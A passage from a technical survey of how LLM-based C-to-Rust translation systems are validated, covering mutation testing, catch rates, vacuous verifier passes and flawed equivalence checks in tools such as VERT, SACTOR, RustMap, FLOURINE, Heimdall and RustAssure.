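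*Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents TRAIL, which applies adversarial search to general advice about translation. TRAIL collects short rules from earlier failures and repairs. Each rule records when it applies, what the Rust should achieve, what it must preserve and what can go wrong. A Challenger agent then writes a small C program designed to break the rule, along with a Rust interface and tests. If a translation that follows the rule fails, another agent proposes a correction.

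One rule for text stored in fixed-size C arrays required the translator to preserve the array's length and the zero byte that ends the text. The Challenger showed that a Rust program could satisfy this rule and still treat the unused zeros at the end of the array as part of the text. The corrected rule requires any text exposed to the rest of the Rust program to stop at the first zero byte. Other translators have also mishandled zero bytes, so one good rule could prevent the same error in many programs.

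TRAIL accepts a corrected rule if the translator, following the new version, passes the challenge it failed under the old one. The corrected rule has therefore been tested only on the challenge it was written to fix. A new challenge in the next round may show that the rule is too narrow, but, as in the Singapore loop, no new challenge tests the last correction.

With GPT-5.4 mini, TRAIL passed all the tests for 69 of the 100 CRUST-Bench projects. It passed 56 without any rules and 63 when it used its rules without challenging them. Challenging the rules raised the count to 66 after one round, 68 after two and 69 after three, and more rounds added nothing. These differences are small, and they appear to come from single runs.

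The scores also rely on a fixed set of tests, a weakness that adversarial search is meant to address. TRAIL's repair step receives results from the project's tests, which appear to be the same tests that produce the final score. If so, 69% is a visible pass rate, measured on tests that guided the repairs. Schesch and Ernst also found that some CRUST-Bench tests rejected faithful translations. Wang, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests doesn't establish equivalence, and they plan to add fuzzing and differential testing.

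Applying the rules to a second benchmark of 20 programs, without further learning, gives better evidence. The number of programs that passed rose from 11 to 14 with GPT-5.4 mini and from 13 to 14 with Kimi K2.5, and stayed at 14 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rules seem to carry over to new programs to some extent, although the largest gain was only three programs.

No independent group appears to have replicated the Singapore ACToR's results. Hassnain did not re-test its output, and Wang, Gu and colleagues did not compare it with TRAIL.

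## Testing the equivalence check itself

The tester starts with a Rust translation that agrees with the C and makes a copy with one small change, such as a different operator or number. The tester then runs the check on this changed copy, called a *mutant*. If the check reports a difference between the mutant and the C, it has caught the planted bug. The tester repeats this with other bugs, planting each one in a fresh copy of the translation. The *catch rate* is the share of mutants that the check catches.

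### A small example

This Rust function decides whether a year is a leap year, and it agrees with its C original:

```rust
fn is_leap(y: u32) -> bool {
    y % 4 == 0 && (y % 100 != 0 || y % 400 == 0)
}
```

Suppose the check compares the two programs on the years 2022, 2023 and 2024, and a script creates seven mutants:

| Change to the function | Caught by 2022 to 2024 | Caught with 1900 added | Caught with 1900 and 2000 added |
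|---|---|---|---|
| `y % 4` becomes `y % 5` | yes | yes | yes |
| `y % 4 == 0` becomes `y % 4 != 0` | yes | yes | yes |
| `y % 100 != 0` becomes `y % 100 == 0` | yes | yes | yes |
| `y % 100` becomes `y % 101` | no | yes | yes |
| `y % 400 == 0` becomes `y % 400 != 0` | no | yes | yes |
| `y % 400` becomes `y % 401` | no | no | yes |
| `y % 4 == 0` becomes `y % 4 <= 0` | no | no | no |

The original three test years run the function's only line of code but catch just three of the seven mutants. The surviving mutants show that the tests lack years that end a century.

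No year can expose the mutant in the bottom row, because an unsigned number is never below zero and `<= 0` therefore means the same as `== 0`. Testers call this an *equivalent mutant* and leave it out of the count, which makes the three catch rates 50%, 83% and 100%. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) points out that a score that includes such mutants can never reach 100%, so developers may distrust an adequate set of tests.

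Survivors that expose a weakness are also easy to dismiss as equivalent. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes an experiment on formally verified code in which 96 of 492 mutants still passed verification. An AI agent sorted the survivors by cause and judged only 10 to be equivalent. Many of the others changed behavior that the specification had left open. A few altered code that prints the final verdict, so the developers extended verification to that code.

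Even a 100% catch rate covers only the kinds of bug that the tester planted. A version of `is_leap` that stored the year in 16 bits would agree with the C on all five years above, but would treat 65,636 as 100 and give the wrong answer. Mutants should therefore include typical translation mistakes. For the translator VERT, Hassnain added a mutant that calculates an integer expression in 32-bit floating point.

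### What the re-test's harnesses could catch

Hassnain measured catch rates, the share of planted bugs detected, for the harnesses used to re-test eight of the eleven translators. The rates apply to Hassnain's harnesses, not the translators' own checks. A planted bug counted as caught only if it caused a wrong output or a crash on an input for which the C code's behavior is well-defined.

| Translator | Planted bugs | Caught |
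|---|---|---|
| C2SaferRust | 1,892 | 20% |
| Washington ACTOR | 393 | at least 42% |
| His2Trans | 113 | 53% |
| SACTOR | 109 | at most 63% |
| VERT, array and float functions | not stated | at least 60% |
| VERT, integer functions | not stated | at least 78% |
| AdaTrans | 410 | at least 75% |
| FLOURINE, functions on simple values | 632 | 88% |
| PtrTrans | 64 | 91% |

The harness for C2SaferRust has the lowest rate despite its 8,574 cases. Hassnain could not show that 935 of the surviving mutants were equivalent, and 619 of these were in code that the inputs never ran. Leaving out the other survivors would raise the rate to about 29%. Of the remaining mutants in code that did run, the harness caught roughly 54%. Inputs that reach more of the code would therefore improve the harness most, although better inputs for the code already reached would help too.

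A low catch rate makes a clean result weak evidence. Suppose a check accepts every correct translation and also accepts a share *m* of the wrong ones. If it accepts a share *a* of all translations, the share that is actually correct is

`c = (a − m) / (1 − m)`.

If a check accepts 90% of translations and has a catch rate of 91%, about 89% of all the translations are correct. With a catch rate of 60%, about 83% are correct, and with a catch rate of 20%, only 50% are.

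By the same calculation, up to 85 of the 149 Washington ACTOR translations could be defective, instead of the 36 in which Hassnain found a defect. The figure of 85 is probably too high, because a translation with several errors is easier to catch than one with a single planted bug. The formula also assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. That assumption is too optimistic for a check inside a repair loop, because the errors left at the end are the ones the check missed.

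Low catch rates are not unusual. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) found that the fuzzers of the time detected only a small percentage of mutants. One reason was that they mostly looked for crashes. A differential test also detects wrong outputs, so it should do better, but only on inputs that trigger the bug.

### How four checks let wrong code through

**VERT's comparison was not feasible.** *VERT* (2024) describes a thorough check that compares the model's Rust with a second Rust program. Fixed rules produce the second program from the C by way of WebAssembly, a portable low-level code format. The check first tries random inputs for up to 120 seconds, using a tool called bolero. It then runs Kani, a *bounded model checker*, which examines every path through the code up to a set number of loop repetitions. Finally, it raises that limit until every possible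 path is covered.

In the released files, however, the Kani harness calls the model's Rust with the fixed value 12 before letting the other program's input be 0 or 1. Hassnain found that none of VERT's 90 recorded passes at the bounded stage reached the comparison. The loop limit is a likely reason. A function that loops *n* times needs 12 repetitions when *n* is 12, and if the limit is lower, Kani drops the path before the comparison and reports success because no comparison is left to fail. All 90 passes are therefore vacuous, and 21 of them are for defective translations.

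Kani can reveal this problem. According to Kani's documentation, the status UNREACHABLE means that no execution can reach a check, so the check holds vacuously. A 2023 post by Kani's developers recommends `kani::cover` for testing whether a harness reaches a given line. With any verifier, a developer can check for vacuity by replacing the comparison with one that always fails. If the verifier still reports success, the original pass was vacuous. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) uses a similar test for mathematical proofs, replacing the statement to be proved with an opaque one and flagging any proof that still succeeds.

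VERT's random testing had a separate fault. The released bolero command only replays saved inputs, and only two of the 506 benchmarks include any, so it compares nothing on the other 504. VERT's records don't show whether its original passes came from this mode or from real fuzzing. Counting the comparisons in each run would have exposed the fault, and so would running the check on a translation that always returns the wrong answer.

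**SACTOR's check missed a test failure.** SACTOR, a translation system by Zhou and colleagues, links each translated function into the original C program and runs the project's tests. It counts the function as verified if every test passes. In the Rust translation of a poker program called Holdem-Odds, a placeholder function returned true for every card. The project's test detected the error and printed a failure message, but it exited with code 0, which conventionally means success. SACTOR's check read only the exit code.

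A developer could find this fault by breaking the program on purpose and seeing whether the check rejects it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that formal verification tools can detect vacuous passes largely automatically, but nothing similar exists for test suites and commands. Developers therefore have to test these themselves for each project, because one project's tests may report failures correctly while another's don't.

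**RustMap compared repaired output.** *RustMap* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its translation of bzip2, a compression program with more than 7,000 lines of C, successfully compresses and decompresses the test files. The released check first runs the Rust program's compressed output through `bzip2recover`, a tool for rescuing data from damaged files, then decompresses the result with the C version.

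Hassnain found that every file the Rust program produces starts with 5,000 zero bytes. The command `bzip2 -d` rejects such files, but the recovery tool skips the damage. Decompressing the output without repairing it first would have exposed the error. A developer could also test the check by adding 5,000 zero bytes to the start of a correct file from the C program. If the check accepts the altered file, it can't detect this kind of damage.

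RustMap's check on 125 smaller programs compares whole logs and reports a difference for every program, so it can't separate good translations from bad ones. Comparing two runs of the same C program is a simple way to detect such false alarms, because a working check should find no difference.

**The FLOURINE release includes rejected translations.** Eniser and colleagues say FLOURINE produces "validated Rust translations". But of the 286 released success files that Hassnain tested, FLOURINE had rejected 20, according to its own logs. In each case, a later candidate from the same experiment passed, but the release contains the rejected first candidate. Hassnain found defects in six of the 20. The other 14 may contain errors that Hassnain's tests missed, or FLOURINE's fuzzer may have rejected them for differences that Hassnain doesn't count, such as those on ranges whose minimum is above their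 maximum.

Rerunning the check on a fresh download of the release would have revealed this mistake, but mutation testing would not have, because the fuzzer worked correctly and the error came afterwards. Developers can also record the tested file's *hash*, a short fingerprint of its contents, with each verdict and compare it with the released file's hash.

### Whether symbolic checks escape overfitting

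A symbolic check runs each program with unknowns in place of its input and records a formula for the result of every path. A solver then searches for values on which the C and Rust results differ, so there is no list of test inputs for a translation to fit. If a translation had a special case for `" 12"`, the solver could return `" 13"` or any other string that the translation gets wrong.

If the solver finds no difference, the result covers every input within the check's limits but none outside them. *Kani* warns that bounded analysis can't guarantee correctness beyond its loop limit. VERT's harnesses also generate lists no longer than the one in a sample call, so they miss any error that needs a longer list. A translation could therefore overfit to the limits of a symbolic check much as it can overfit to a set of tests.

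*Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) translates eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, from C to Rust. It compiles both versions to the same low-level bytecode and uses a solver to compare their return values, stored data and emitted events. If the solver finds a difference, a model classifies the cause as either a bug in the C or a mistake in the translation. The system sends translation mistakes back for repair.

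Heimdall verified 109 of 115 programs. It verified only part of three others and reached no verdict on the last three, because the analysis became too large. In a comparison on 51 programs, coding agents without Heimdall's checks always produced Rust that compiled, but only 6 to 11 translations per model passed the equivalence check.

Of the 34 systems Hassnain surveyed, Heimdall is the only one whose developers tested their check on translations they knew to be wrong. They used several methods:

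- They ran 43 types of bytecode instruction on 200 random inputs each and compared the results with an independent interpreter. All 43 agreed, and the comparison turned up a bug in the interpreter.
- They compared ten whole programs with the Linux kernel on 200 network packets each and found no differences.
- They checked programs against themselves 359 times, without a false alarm.
- They changed single fields in the bytecode and kept the 119 mutants that behaved differently in the interpreter. The checker caught all 119.

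If those mutants were a random sample, the true miss rate for mutants of this kind would be at most about 2.5%, with 95% confidence. However, keeping only mutants that the interpreter could expose favors bugs that show up easily. This filter could discard a mutant as harmless when it differs on one rare input. Changing a field in bytecode may also produce simpler errors than those a language model makes.

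*Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* (2026) reports a similar test of a proof-based check for translated chip designs. The author used mutants because hand-picked wrong examples "can share my blind spots". The check accepted no mutant that a separate simulator had shown to be wrong, but only 17 of the 281 mutants judged by both changed the design's behavior. By the same calculation, which depends on those 17 rather than the full 281, the true miss rate could be as high as 16%.

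When comparing the C and Rust, Heimdall also assumes that every call to a kernel function succeeds and that uninitialized memory is zero. Dasu and colleagues chose these assumptions so that the Rust could fix common bugs in the C without failing the check. In one program, the C sends its event even if it fails to read a string, while the verified Rust stops without sending anything.

That change is an improvement, but the same assumption could hide a mistake. If the C code handled a failed call correctly and the Rust code did not, the standard check would still verify the translation. A failed call can be well-defined in C, so Heimdall's definition is weaker than equivalence on every well-defined input. Dasu and colleagues can switch off either assumption to look for bugs. Mutants that change only the error handling would show how much the standard setting misses.

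Some behavior is also hard to express in the formulas. Heimdall's symbolic analysis treats an *atomic* update, which other processors can't interrupt, the same as an ordinary one. To compensate, a separate scan counts the atomic instructions in both programs and rejects the Rust if it has fewer than the C. Dasu and colleagues call this method coarse, since matching totals don't prove that the right updates are atomic.

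Dasu and colleagues also ran ten verified translations alongside their C originals 100 times each, and the events they compared matched every time. These runs didn't depend on the symbolic model, but they covered only a few ordinary workloads.

*RustAssure* describes a check that examines one function at a time. It replaces calls to other functions with unknown values, which lets it test a function even when the rest of the translation doesn't compile. It then turns the C and Rust results into graphs and counts the changes needed to make one match the other.

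Comparing graphs is simpler than using a solver, but it can reject correct code because two different formulas can have the same meaning. For example, it treats `x + x` and `2 * x` as different unless an earlier step rewrites them into the same form. For two libraries, 85.7% and 88.2% of the functions the check flagged were wrong.

The RustAssure paper also reports that the tool missed none of the known bugs in those libraries. But the known bugs were those found by running the libraries' own tests, using FLOURINE's fuzzer and reading the code. Planting bugs would have provided a list of errors that didn't depend on those methods.

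Replacing calls with unknown values also removes behavior from the comparison. One of the two libraries, libcsv, reads tables of text and passes each field to a *callback*, a function supplied by the calling program. If the user selects an option for it, the C version passes a null pointer for an unquoted empty field and an empty string for a field written as `""`. Hassnain found that the Rust version passes an empty slice in both cases, so the calling program can't distinguish `a,,b` from `a,"",b`.

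RustAssure's check can't detect this difference because it replaces the callback with a stub. Its records contain no verdict for the function, so this is a gap in the check rather than a recorded false pass. A mutant that changes only what the callback receives would have exposed the gap. Recording every callback and its arguments in order, and comparing them as part of the program's output, would fix this.

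**Full proofs.** Researchers are building checks that produce complete proofs, as in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026). A sound proof removes the risk that the programs differ on an untested input, but only within the scope of the theorem it proves. *Pre-QED* (2026) warns that a library can be labeled "verified" when its theorem covers only one sequence of calls. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) argues that a single verification rate hides separate questions, including whether the verifier accepted the code and whether the specification describes the intended behavior. In translation, the C program can supply the intended behavior, but someone still has to decide which inputs and outputs the theorem covers.

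### What a success rate should report

Hassnain recommends that developers compare every output on inputs the repair loop never saw, confirm that a verifier reaches its comparison, release exactly what the check accepted, and report how they tested the check. None of the 34 surveyed systems reports both a held-out result and a test of its check on known-wrong translations. Readers need several details to judge a published rate:

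- **Outputs:** which results, files, errors and callbacks the check compares, and whether anything alters them first.
- **Inputs:** where they come from, how many comparisons took place, and whether the loop saw any of them. For a symbolic check, this means its limits and assumptions.
- **Catch rate:** how many bugs of each kind the developers planted, how many the check caught, and how they identified equivalent mutants.
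- **Unfinished cases:** how many translations timed out or used features that the check doesn't support, and how the rate counts them.
- **Released files:** whether the check still accepts them when someone runs it on a fresh download.

A short statement can cover most of this, for example: "The check accepted 180 of 200 translations, and we count four timeouts as failures. It compared return values and printed output, but not files, on 3,000 random inputs per translation that were not used in the repair loop. It caught 240 of 300 planted bugs, after we removed 12 equivalent mutants. Rerunning it on the released files gave the same verdicts." The catch rate is 80%, so by the formula above, about 175 of the 200 translations are likely to be correct in the behavior that the check compares.
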